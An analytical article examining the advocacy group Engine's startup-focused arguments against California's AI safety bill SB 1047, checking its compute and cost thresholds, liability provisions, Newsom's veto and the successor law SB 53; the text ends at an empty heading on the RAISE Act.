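# Criticism of Kate Tummarello and Engine's startup arguments against AI safety rules

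## Engine's startup case against California's SB 1047

Engine is a nonprofit in Washington, D.C., that lobbies for technology startups and publishes research about them. It has been active since 2011. It is legally split into an advocacy arm, a 501(c)(4) that can lobby fairly freely, and a research foundation, a 501(c)(3) whose donors can deduct their gifts but whose lobbying is tightly limited. Engine says that it works with thousands of startups, that most of them cannot afford a lobbyist, and that it acts independently of the technology companies and philanthropies that fund it.

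In 2024 Engine opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, because it expected the bill to hurt startups. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Defenders of the bill answered that its duties applied only to developers of the largest and most expensive models, which in practice would exclude small startups. Another objection is that Engine gets some of its funding from large technology companies, which may weaken its claim to speak for small ones.

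Kate Tummarello is Engine's executive director. She joined in 2017 and became policy director in 2019, according to Competition Policy International's *Kate Tummarello*, and worked on privacy, telecommunications and the liability of online intermediaries, the companies that host or carry what other people post. Earlier, according to SXSW's *Kate Tummarello*, she was a technology journalist at outlets including Politico and The Hill, then worked at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. In a letter Engine published at the start of 2024, Tummarello said Engine had a staff of six and called the sudden interest in AI "only one facet" of the previous year, which had also brought the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank and a run of state bills on privacy and children's safety.

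### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, unveiled SB 1047 in February 2024. Three advocacy groups co-sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth movement. The bill imposed duties on developers of "covered models", meaning AI models above a set size and, after amendments, a set cost.

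The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) details the March version of the bill, under which a developer's duties began before training. The developer first had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out that the planned model would have a "hazardous capability". That term covered helping someone create a mass-casualty weapon or do at least $500 million of damage through a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered a model doing damage on that scale by itself, through conduct that would be criminal if a human did it. A capability counted only if the harm would be significantly harder to cause without the model. A developer that could rule out any such capability certified this under penalty of perjury.

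A developer that could not do this could still train the model under safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained. It had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write and follow a safety protocol that described its testing, with audits as appropriate. After training, it had to run the tests, and it could not release the model while an unreasonable risk remained. Once the model was in use, it had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state attorney general could sue only over actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty could be up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones.

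The text of SB 1047 kept changing. In July, Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, described annual audits and a certificate of compliance that developers would sign under penalty of perjury. By late August, the bill's central duty was to take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophic harm. The shutdown requirement stayed in, but California dropped it, among other provisions, when it returned to the subject in 2025 with SB 53. In its analysis of that bill, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that developers would only have to disclose whether they could shut a model down.

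The Senate passed SB 1047 in May by 32 votes to 1. Trade groups for the largest technology companies had opposed the bill from the start, and Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024) reports that opposition from startups and their investors grew louder in May. By the summer, the opponents included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the startup incubator Y Combinator, and an alliance of companies led by Meta and IBM. The AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun also opposed the bill, while Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. By then, opponents regularly argued that the bill would hurt startups. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, from the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, says the bill "discriminates against AI startup developers".

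### The letter of 6 August 2024

The bill came before the Assembly Appropriations Committee in August. On 6 August, the venture capital association NVCA (2024) wrote to the committee's chair to oppose it, and Engine sent its own letter the same day. Nathan Lindfors, Engine's policy director, signed Engine's letter, so its words are his and the organisation's, not Tummarello's. He addressed it to Wiener but used it to encourage Wiener's colleagues to vote the bill down.

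In Engine (2024), Lindfors accepted Wiener's statement that the bill, if it were in force that day, would reach only a "very small handful" of developers, but objected that this left out its effect on everybody else. Startups build on models that larger developers release, and they benefit when those developers compete on price and quality, so a law that discouraged developers from building models could hurt a startup that had no duties under it. Some startups might also become model developers "in the near future".

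Engine's most technical objection was that certifying a model as safe before training it, and therefore before testing it, would be "guesswork at best or disingenuous at worst". Chris Lengerich, the founder of Context Fund and another opponent of the bill, had made the same point more sharply to Bloomberg Law in June. He said that perjury makes sense for statements about the past, but here a developer would be swearing to a forecast, which a judge and jury might assess ten years later. This is a fair criticism of the certificate but a weaker one of the bill, because even the March version did not require anyone to certify. Engine did not mention that a developer that could not honestly rule out a hazard could say so and train under the safeguards. It also did not mention that a developer that made a mistake in good faith stayed in compliance if it reported the error in time and stopped operating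 the model until it had fixed the problem.

Lindfors also objected that the bill attached steep penalties to a developer's judgement about its model. He thought the law should instead target harmful uses and the people responsible for them. Engine takes the same position on other subjects. Its *Startup Policy Agenda* (2025) defends the American rules that protect websites from lawsuits over what their users post, and argues that a young company cannot attract investors if it must always be ready for such suits. The two sides disagreed in large part about whether the maker of a very powerful AI model is in the same position as the host of a comment section.

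Engine also expected the bill to reduce the supply of open models, whose trained weights anyone can download and modify, because their developers could be held liable for what others did with them. Startups value these models because someone else has already paid for the expensive initial training. A startup can then fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further for its own task.

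He also called the bill's thresholds arbitrary. He argued that they reflected what was possible in 2024, while computing gets cheaper every year, and that officials might later raise them to keep up with the most advanced models or lower them to cover more companies. He considered amendments to the thresholds "an improvement" but thought they did not fix the bill's scope.

His last argument was that one state's AI law would be a step towards a patchwork of state rules, which a company with no legal department would find harder to follow than a single national standard. Engine has since pressed this point harder than any other in the letter. Its 2026 *Digesting Trump's AI wishlist for Congress* counted more than 1,600 AI-related state proposals that year and called federal preemption, under which a national law overrides state ones, a key priority for startups. The argument has little to do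 with the content of SB 1047, since it would apply equally to a state law that Engine thought well designed.

Lindfors called the bill's proposal for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research, a beneficial provision, because computing power is one of the main costs that keep startups out of AI development. He wanted California to pursue the idea through a different bill. He also recommended regulating problematic outputs and high-risk applications rather than the technology itself.

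The letter is more measured than Engine's *Startup News Digest 08/09/24* (2024), which three days later described the bill to Engine's own readers as "a broad preclearance regulatory system" aimed at "unlikely" harms. The letter makes no claim about how likely the harms were. The word "preclearance" is also hard to reconcile with the bill. Under the March version, developers assessed their own models and filed the results with the state, and no official had to approve a model before its training or release. Engine did not address the bill's protection for employees who report dangerous practices. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) found that the technology giants had also said little about whistleblowers, though they were vocal about the rest of the bill.

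### The coalition letter and the veto

Later that month Engine and seven other organisations asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. The others were NetChoice, the R Street Institute, the Chamber of Progress, Context Fund, TechFreedom, the Bay Area Council and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. R Street's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) is dated 27 August, while the copy published by NetChoice (2024) gives only the month.

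The eight signers acknowledged that the bill's supporters had adopted amendments in good faith, but repeated Engine's main argument that the bill should regulate the misuse of models rather than their development. They also objected that the bill tied its cost threshold to the average market price of cloud computing, which they doubted anyone could calculate because large customers negotiate private discounts. They regretted that amendments had reduced CalCompute, the one part of the bill Engine had liked, to a feasibility study.

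The coalition went much further than Lindfors had on the danger itself. The signers called the harms "entirely theoretical", arguing that nobody had yet used an AI model to cause mass casualties. That is weak support for a veto. A law against catastrophes is meant to prevent the first one, so the lack of a precedent cannot settle whether the precaution is worth the burden it imposes. The signers' other evidence was research concluding that language models cannot acquire new skills independently, which does not address the first case listed in the bill, a person using a model to help build a weapon.

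After the veto, Engine reported in *Veto of controversial AI bill opens door to better approaches* that startups were "breathing a sigh of relief". Engine asked policymakers for voluntary guidance on responsible development, a larger pool of AI talent, and computing power and data delivered to startups through the incubators they already use.

### Tummarello's own statements and the phrase "little tech"

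Tummarello appears to have published nothing on SB 1047. Her clearest statement on AI legislation, from about March 2026, concerns a very different kind of bill, the Small AI Innovators Empowerment Act. The bill, from Representatives Suhas Subramanyam and Jay Obernolte, would order a federal study of the conditions that small AI companies face, including how regulation affects the technologies they use. In the endorsement that Engine released, Tummarello said that lawmakers need "a firm grasp of the realities faced by AI startups" to regulate or promote AI soundly. That is compatible with both the August letter and support for a well-drafted safety law, so it is weak evidence of her view on SB 1047. She has also taken part in public discussion of liability more generally. CES's *Kate Tummarello* lists her for a January panel on abusive lawsuits as a hidden tax on innovation.

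Many of the bill's opponents spoke for "little tech", a label for startups as opposed to the largest technology companies. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called it "our term" in *The Little Tech Agenda* on 5 July 2024, and their essay did much to spread it, but the phrase was already in use. A speaker in Y Combinator's *Standing Up For Startups* (2024), a video from 13 June, says that little tech "can and should exist", and Fei-Fei Li had used the phrase a week earlier when she criticised SB 1047 to Bloomberg Law. In April 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator helped launch the American Innovators Network, a lobbying coalition to represent what they called America's "Little Tech ecosystem", according to Axios' *Little Tech launches new policy coalition* (2025).

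Engine keeps its distance from the label "Little Tech." In the unsigned introduction to its 2025 policy agenda, it puts the term in quotation marks and warns that "no one can credibly speak for all of" it. It also distinguishes itself from trade associations with members and from investors with portfolio companies, which looks like a dig at Andreessen Horowitz. Engine had practical reasons for this distinction. By its own figures, only about 1 percent of startups ever receive venture capital, and the average seed-stage startup, which has just raised its first outside funding, has about $55,000 a month to cover all its costs. Tummarello does not seem to have used the term in public.

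### Whom the critics were answering

Very little of the criticism of the startup argument names Engine, and none seems to target Tummarello personally over SB 1047. Most of it responds to other people who made the same argument. Wiener's best-known rebuttal, a public letter in the summer of 2024, responded to what he called "inaccurate, inflammatory statements" by Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety is tied to one of the bill's co-sponsors, said that venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill "irrespective of its content". Neither Engine nor Tummarello comes up in Goldman's article or in Bloomberg Law's.

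Some of these replies apply to Engine better than others. The harshest attack on the label, Tech Policy Press' *The Little Tech Agenda is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, argues that Andreessen Horowitz uses politics to promote its own investments. Engine has no portfolio to promote, so a charge of self-interest against it has to rest on its donors. Wiener's main factual reply was that the attorney general could sue a developer only if its model cost more than $100 million to train, it had neglected its safety duties, and a catastrophe had followed. This is a good answer to a founder who fears a lawsuit. But Lindfors had already granted that the bill would reach very few developers at first, and his letter relied on the claims that the thresholds would not hold and that the bill's effects on larger companies would hurt startups.

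## 2024: whether the bill's thresholds exempted startups

Whether the thresholds would have exempted startups depends on how SB 1047 defined a covered model, and that definition changed three times between June and August 2024. Every version started from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and set the threshold at 10^26 operations.

### How the definition changed

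Until June, the bill covered a model if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations, or with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Startups had most reason to fear the second test. Training methods improve each year, so the compute needed to match 2024 performance would have fallen towards the amounts that smaller companies use. Critics made this point at the time, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, and Wiener dropped the test.

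The 5 June text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) shows both the old wording and its replacement. Under the new wording, to be covered, a model had to use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing at average cloud prices. The dollar threshold would rise with inflation from 2026.

The second change, on 20 June, concerned fine-tuning. Until then the main duties fell on whoever had trained the original model. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) treats this as a real defect of the May text, since one company could alter another's model indefinitely without taking over the liability. The 5 June text began to fix this by no longer counting a model as a derivative if someone had fine-tuned it with more than a quarter of the original training compute. The 20 June text replaced that fraction with a fixed threshold.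 Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations had made a new covered model and became its developer. The change protected the original developers, but it could also make the bill apply to fine-tuners. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), which proposed the change, also gave state officials the power to reset both compute thresholds from 2027. It attached no dollar amount to the fine-tuning threshold.

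The third change was a $10 million threshold for fine-tuning. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's co-sponsors, summarised the new amendments on 15 August. His *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* (2024) said that a person who used less than $10 million worth of compute to fine-tune a covered model would not be a developer and would have no obligations. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) dates the next printed version to 19 August, so Engine's letter of 6 August responded to the text of 3 July, which had the $100 million test but not the $10 million one.

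| Text of the bill | Training a model | Fine-tuning a covered model | Timing relative to Engine's letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 5 June | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | No separate line | Before |
| 5 June | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Over 25 percent of the original compute ended derivative status | Before |
| 20 June and 3 July | Unchanged | At least 3×10^25 operations | Before |
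| From 19 August | Unchanged | At least 3×10^25 operations and over $10 million | After |

### Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz and Brookings

In a letter to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz on 1 July, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) wrote that the $100 million test confined the bill's duties to "large labs, not startups". He said that no publicly released model had yet used 10^26 operations, and that he had added the dollar test partly to avoid covering startups by accident. In one passage he mentioned that "massive amounts of compute" spent on fine-tuning could also trigger obligations, but elsewhere he wrote as if the $100 million test were the only trigger.

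Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August that the bill did apply to startups. The firm called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless", saying that even early-stage AI startups routinely had training costs above it. It also objected that the bill covered fine-tuning "regardless of training costs" and set no threshold for "covered model derivatives", the bill's term for copies and lightly modified versions of a covered model. The firm concluded that the law would in practice apply to "anyone who has access to a covered model and modifies it". It also expected the thresholds to cover many startups as the technology advanced.

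A Brookings article published on 27 September, two days before the veto, called the idea that the bill directly applied to startups, small businesses and academics "potentially the most widespread misrepresentation" of SB 1047. It said that Andreessen Horowitz had misconstrued the word "developer", and it also criticised statements by Fei-Fei Li and the Chamber of Progress. The article did not mention Engine, and its criticism would not have applied well to Engine, since Lindfors had conceded that very few developers would have duties at first.

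Brookings was right about the main point. The 3 July text of the bill put the safety duties on a "developer", defined as someone who performs the initial training of a covered model, either by training a model from scratch with enough compute or by fine-tuning a covered model with enough compute. A startup that connected a covered model to its own software, or fine-tuned it lightly, made a derivative but did not become a developer. The bill mentioned derivatives because the original developer had to guard against the harm they might cause. The lack of a threshold for derivatives therefore made the large developer's job harder but gave the startup no duties.

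Andreessen Horowitz was nonetheless right that the bill's fine-tuning threshold had no cost test when the firm wrote its letter. Brookings passed over this and compared the firm's sentence with a later version of the bill, which had added a cost test. The omission made little difference in 2024, because 3×10^25 operations would have cost tens of millions of dollars.

The firm's evidence that the bill's reach would grow was weaker. It counted three existing models above 3×10^25 operations: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and, probably, OpenAI's GPT-4. But that threshold applied to the compute used to fine-tune a model the bill already covered. The firm had counted models by their total training compute, for which the threshold was 10^26 operations, more than three times as high. If Wiener was right that no released model had reached that threshold, a startup could not have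 created a covered model that summer by fine-tuning a released one.

### The limits against a startup's budget

Engine's own research can be used to check whether the bill would have covered startups directly. *Startups and AI policy*, a September 2023 Engine article by Jung and Lindfors, put the money available to the average seed-stage startup at about $655,000 a year. (Lindfors also signed the letter.) At that rate, a startup spending all its money on a model would take about 153 years to reach the $100 million threshold and about 15 years to reach the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning.

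The article gives other reasons to think that most startups were far below the bill's threshold. Jung and Lindfors put the cost of training GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, at more than $4 million, or about 4 percent of the threshold. They also wrote that most startups developing their own models build them for a niche rather than for general use. One of their examples is BeeHero, which uses cheap sensors in hives to monitor bees' health.

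An average doesn't show how much money the best-funded startups have, and Engine's objection to thresholds never depended on it. Jung and Lindfors argued that a threshold is often a "crutch for strenuous regulation". In their view, lawmakers add one because they know that small companies cannot bear the rules, and a growing company then faces obligations that its older rivals never faced at the same stage. This complaint is reasonable for many laws, but it applies poorly to SB 1047. If no released model had crossed 10^26 operations, the incumbents had not avoided the rules by releasing such models earlier. Google or Meta would have had the same duties as a newcomer when it trained a model of that size.

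### Whether cheaper computing would draw startups in

Lindfors's main reply to the exemption was that cheaper computing would erode it.

In 2024, a leading chip managed roughly 4×10^14 useful operations a second in training. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. If the market price is $2 an hour, the computing costs $139 million, and a model just over the compute threshold is covered. If the price falls to $1, the same computing costs $69 million, and the model is no longer covered.

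At *p* dollars per chip-hour, $100 million buys 1.44×10^26 ÷ *p* operations. A developer had to exceed both that number and 10^26, so the larger of the two was the effective threshold.

| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations a model had to exceed |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $208 million | 10^26 |
| $2.00 | $139 million | 10^26 |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.44×10^26 |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.88×10^26 |

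Once computing cost less than about $1.44 an hour, any further fall in price let developers train larger models without coming under the bill. Engine had feared the opposite, that falling prices would bring startups under it. That worry was sound under the bill's wording before 5 June, when the definition contained no dollar amount and cheaper computing would have brought 10^26 operations within reach of smaller companies. According to Brookings, the cost test was added for that reason. Lindfors wrote two months after the change but argued as though the threshold still depended on compute alone.

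People on both sides of the bill had noticed the reversal by June. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who strongly supported SB 1047, complained in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the bill had previously grown stricter over time and would now grow weaker. He cited a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, or $110 million on an older type of chip. At the lower figure, a model could already exceed the compute threshold and still escape the bill. Opponents considered the change unfair. The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) objected that a company which trained a model above the threshold would be "regulated in perpetuity", while a competitor that waited six months for cheaper computing could avoid the rules.

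The bill might still have come to cover more models for another reason. Andreessen Horowitz cited an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the compute used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold each year. Unless the price of computing fell as fast, the largest training runs would keep getting more expensive and more of them would pass $100 million. But the developer of each of those models would have used over $100 million worth of computing to train it. The firm also compared the bill to export controls of the 1990s, whose definition of a "supercomputer" would include a modern smartphone. Those controls measured speed, and the phone would have stayed exempt if they had also included a price test.

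Engine's argument is much stronger for fine-tuning. On 6 August the fine-tuning threshold was still set only in operations, with no dollar minimum. With the same chip, 3×10^25 operations take about 21 million chip-hours and cost $42 million at $2 an hour. At 25 cents an hour they would cost $5 million, or about eight years of the average seed-stage startup's funds. That is far too much for most startups, but the protection would have shrunk as prices fell, as Lindfors predicted. He did not mention this gap specifically, though he warned that the bill "might" regulate startups' fine-tuning and other modifications. The $10 million floor closed the gap less than two weeks after his letter. Calvin attributed the August amendments to conversations with industry, academics and the open-source community, and there is no sign that Engine's letter prompted them.

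### What officials and later legislatures could change

Lindfors had also warned that officials could raise or lower the thresholds. He expected even raising them to affect "more activities and entities", which is hard to follow because a higher threshold covers fewer models. Lowering them is the more natural worry, and he compared that to the spread of the federal income tax.

Officials could have lowered the compute threshold. The final text would have let California's Government Operations Agency set new compute thresholds for training and fine-tuning from 1 January 2027, subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models. Andreessen Horowitz had complained that the July text gave the agency this power without requirements or guardrails. That was an exaggeration, because the Assembly committee's June analysis describes a duty to keep the definition aimed at the models that "pose the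 greatest risk of enabling critical harms". But that standard is loose enough that officials could have read it in more than one way.

The bill set the $100 million and $10 million thresholds, adjusted only for inflation, and the co-sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* says the agency "cannot change the monetary thresholds". The law-firm blog Inside Global Tech interpreted the $100 million threshold the same way. Even if the agency had lowered the compute threshold for training to a single operation, the bill would have covered only developers who used more than $100 million worth of computing. With the chip in the example, at $2 an hour, the effective threshold would have fallen from 10^26 operations to 7.2×10^25. That would have brought some large models under the bill, but no startup with an ordinary budget.

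The July text let officials set the fine-tuning threshold from 2027 without a minimum dollar amount, so Lindfors had grounds to distrust that power when he wrote Engine's letter. By the time Engine signed the coalition's veto request later in August, the bill included a minimum. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) nevertheless warned that the agency could revise the definition of a covered model, and did not mention that the agency could not change the dollar limits.

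A later legislature could have rewritten the bill's thresholds, as it could any statute. Taken alone, that possibility would be a reason to oppose any law with a threshold. California's next attempt, SB 53, moved in the other direction in 2025, when the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a revenue test to spare smaller startups.

### Startups that can spend $100 million

Wiener's "not startups" was too absolute. Some startups raise hundreds of millions of dollars, and the bill did not exempt companies for being young, unprofitable or backed by venture capital. The bill's supporters were more careful on their campaign site, where *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* claims only that "the vast majority of startups" were not covered. In *In Support of SB 1047*, Aaronson wrote that the $100 million provision was meant to target "only the big players", and his examples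 included OpenAI and Anthropic. Both were young, privately held companies that had grown on investors' money. Whether they still counted as startups in 2024 depends mostly on how the word is defined.

Andreessen Horowitz had a point about companies like these, but its evidence did not show that such cases were routine. The firm cited the amounts that AI startups had raised, whereas the bill's $100 million threshold applied to the cost of computing for each model. A startup with $300 million would have had duties under SB 1047 if it used $120 million worth of computing on one model that also passed the computing-power threshold, but not if it trained six separate models for $50 million each. Salaries and data did not count towards the cost threshold. But the bill valued computing at market prices, so a startup could have crossed it using donated or discounted chips without ever having $100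 million to spend.

Companies near the limit would also have had to work out whether they were above it. Here the coalition's complaint that nobody could establish an average market price is partly fair. In the example, 10^26 operations would cost $90 million at an estimated $1.30 per chip-hour, but $111 million at $1.60. The bill required developers to make a reasonable estimate themselves, and a developer in that range would have wanted legal advice. The opponents who wrote in June feared that regulators would also inspect the finances of companies below the limit to make sure they stayed there. A startup that had spent $2 million on a model could have used its cloud bill to show that it was below the limit.

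## 2024 to 2026: whether rules on large models harm startups indirectly

Almost no startup would have reached SB 1047's $100 million threshold, but Engine's better argument is that the bill would have hurt startups through their suppliers. In *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* (2025), Engine accepts that SB 1047 was "aimed at only the most resource-heavy models" but argues that it would still have "rippled through the startup ecosystem" because startups build their products on those models.

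The argument is that if a law makes developers liable for what other people do with their models, they will release fewer models or restrict them more. They will be most reluctant to release open models, since they lose control of a model once others have downloaded it. Startups will then have fewer models to choose from and will pay more. The bill's supporters had a reply to each step, but most only weaken the argument without defeating it.

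### Liability for other people's misuse

Wiener's amendments of August 2024 dealt mainly with liability. They replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" against catastrophic harm with a duty to take "reasonable care", which Calvin defined as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. Under the final text from the California Legislature, a court could compare a developer's safety protocol with those of developers of similarly powerful models. A developer that was as careful as its rivals would have had a decent defence, even if someone misused its model. The coalition letter that Engine signed later that month did not address this change. In the copy on the R Street Institute's site, the signers quoted members of Congress who objected to making developers "completely control" how people use their models, though reasonable care does not require such control.

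Another amendment, on modified models, made a developer responsible only for harm that its own model had caused or "materially enabled". In Calvin's example, a developer would not be liable if a criminal made its safe model dangerous but could just as easily have built a dangerous one from scratch. This helped the makers of open models, but not in the case they had most reason to fear, where the downloaded model made the attack easier. Developers still had to test for that possibility, including the risk that someone would remove a model's safeguards. Engine was right that a developer could be liable for a stranger's misuse, but the amendments largely limited this liability to careless developers.

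Despite these changes, Engine still described SB 1047 in autumn 2025 as requiring "a safety determination at the outset". The final bill required developers to write a safety plan before training, but they did not have to assess the model itself until they were about to use or release it.

Supporters also argued that the liability was not new. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, ordinary negligence law already required developers to take reasonable care, and the bill only made that duty clearer. In some cases the bill would add little to existing liability, which supports their argument. Suppose a criminal does $500 million of damage with a model that cost $100 million in computing to train, and a court finds that the developer was negligent. Ordinary law could already make the developer pay the full $500 million. The bill's penalty for a first violation, capped at 10 percent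 of the computing cost, would add at most $10 million, or 2 percent.

But the negligence reply assumes that courts would hold a developer negligent for a stranger's crime, which was far from settled for AI models. The bill also went beyond negligence law, which mostly makes people pay for harm after it happens. It required developers to pay for annual audits whether or not anything went wrong, and it banned them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of catastrophe. The reply therefore shows that Engine exaggerated the new liability, but the bill may still have given developers new reasons to hold models back.

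### Whether developers would hold models back

The final bill required developers to be able to shut down only models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". That limit removed one strong reason to withhold open models, since developers cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. Startups that used a model through the developer's own servers could still lose access in a shutdown. The bill required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, but did not mention ordinary business customers.

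Mozilla (2024), the research group EleutherAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face shared Engine's worry about open models and wrote to Wiener two days after Engine did. They supported responsible development but wanted changes so that the bill would not harm the open-source community. These organisations publish and distribute open models themselves, so their concern carries some weight. However, they wrote a week before the August amendments and were objecting to the earlier text. According to Bloomberg Law, startups that opposed the bill feared that Meta, whose open models many of them used, would close its models to reduce its liability.

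The best evidence that a developer might withhold a model because of regulation came from Europe. In a letter to Wiener released by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren said the risk was "not entirely speculative", because Meta had recently decided not to release advanced multimodal models (which handle images or sound as well as text) in Europe. She attributed the decision to Europe's precautionary rules. Meta's decision is only a loose guide to SB 1047, because European technology law covers much more than catastrophic risk, including how companies use personal data.

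The bill was also meant to keep some models off the market. Withholding a model that would make it much easier to build a biological weapon is an intended benefit, even if a startup would have liked to use that model. Engine's argument depends on developers withholding models that are safe enough to release because they are unsure where a court would draw the line. That is plausible, but Engine gives no estimate in its letter or later articles of how often it would happen.

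### What startups would have lost

Wiener said in July 2024 that no publicly released model had crossed the bill's compute threshold. If so, the bill would not have covered the open models startups were using that summer, and Meta could have kept releasing models of the same size. Even if developers had reacted as Engine feared, the harm to startups would have come later, as the best models grew past the threshold and startups had to use smaller ones or pay for closed ones.

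Some companies that built on other people's models supported the bill anyway. Simon Last, a co-founder of the productivity-software company Notion, wrote to California's leaders on 16 August 2024 that Notion would face no new burdens and was "not concerned about indirect effects". Last thought the bill would help startups because a catastrophe caused by one AI product would damage trust in all of them. The AI startups Imbue and Magic also backed the bill.

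Notion's letter is the most direct reply to Engine because Notion is the kind of customer that Engine said would suffer. Its support shows that relying on large models did not automatically give a company reason to oppose the bill. But the letter is little evidence about the smallest startups, because Notion claimed more than 100 million users, and a company of that size can negotiate with several suppliers and absorb a price rise that would hurt a startup with a few months of money left.

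Last also made an objection that is harder for Engine to answer. Engine wanted the law to target harmful uses rather than models, and Last replied that it would be a "crippling burden" to make application developers solely responsible for the safety of systems they had not built. Most AI startups are application developers, so rules on uses tend to fall on them directly. Engine itself warned in its *Startup News Digest 08/15/25* (2025) that many startups in finance, health care, education and employment would face the strictest duties under Colorado's AI law, which regulated AI by how risky its use was. Engine could reply that it wants to punish people who misuse AI, not to license every sensitive use, but its 2024 letter recommended regulating "high-risk applications", which is roughly what Colorado did.

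The final bill would have voided any contract that shifted a developer's liability under the bill to its customers. Startups would not have had to accept a supplier's legal risk to get access, though the provision could also have made a developer worried about liability more likely to refuse access. Earlier versions would have required a uniform price schedule from developers and cloud providers, but Wiener removed this requirement in the August amendments after startups and larger companies warned of unintended consequences. Even with that requirement, a developer could have raised its prices for everyone.

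The bill's supporters also offered startups cheap computing. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, says SB 1047 "established CalCompute" to provide it to researchers and startups. This overstates the final bill, which created a consortium to design the cluster and report by January 2026, and only if the legislature provided money. A working CalCompute could have lowered the cost of training or fine-tuning small models, but it would not have replaced a large model that its developer had decided to withhold.

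### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Engine wrote in 2025 that Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 "over these concerns", meaning the discouragement of model development, the loss of open models and the effect on startups. The veto message gives this only limited support. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) warned of "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement" and objected that the bill set strict standards for even basic functions if a large system performed them. He wanted more attention to whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or used sensitive data, which was similar to what Engine had asked for. But he did not mention startups, open models or developers' liability for misuse.

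Newsom objected that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, SB 1047 could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. This was one of his main objections, and it was awkward for Engine because a bill that fixed the problem would have covered more small developers. Newsom also rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Wiener complained that Newsom's veto message criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, but Engine's summary included only the criticism that it went too far.

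### SB 53

Newsom signed a successor a year later, which did not cover smaller models either. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, the same compute threshold as before. It puts heavier duties on developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had proposed a revenue test of $100 million to spare smaller startups. The legislature acknowledges in the law's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks, and it leaves that to future legislation.

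The large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must follow it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that a developer below the revenue line has lighter duties. Such a developer must publish a short report with each new model, covering details such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses, and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

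Lindfors feared in 2024 that cheaper computing could bring smaller companies under rules for large models. That argument worked badly against SB 1047, which had a test based on training cost, but it is stronger against SB 53, which dropped the test. If computing fell to 50 cents per chip-hour, a developer could reach 10^26 operations for about $35 million and SB 53 would still cover it. But a startup covered this way would have only the lighter duties until its revenue passed $500 million. Fine-tuning someone else's model does not trigger those duties either, unless the startup itself uses more than 10^26 operations.

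The change in liability matters more to Engine's argument. SB 53 does not ban the release of risky models or impose a general duty to prevent others from misusing them. A developer can face a penalty for failing to publish its framework, failing to follow it or misleading the public about it, but a customer's crime does not by itself put the developer in violation. This removes most of Engine's stated reason for expecting developers to withhold their models.

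Engine was also milder about SB 53, calling it a "dialed-back" version of SB 1047 that would add cost and uncertainty to model development, but not to the same degree. It wrongly said that developers would have to share their safety plans every three months. They must review their published framework once a year. The three-month schedule applies to the summaries they send to the state's Office of Emergency Services about risks from models they use internally, and they can propose a different schedule.

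### The RAISE Act

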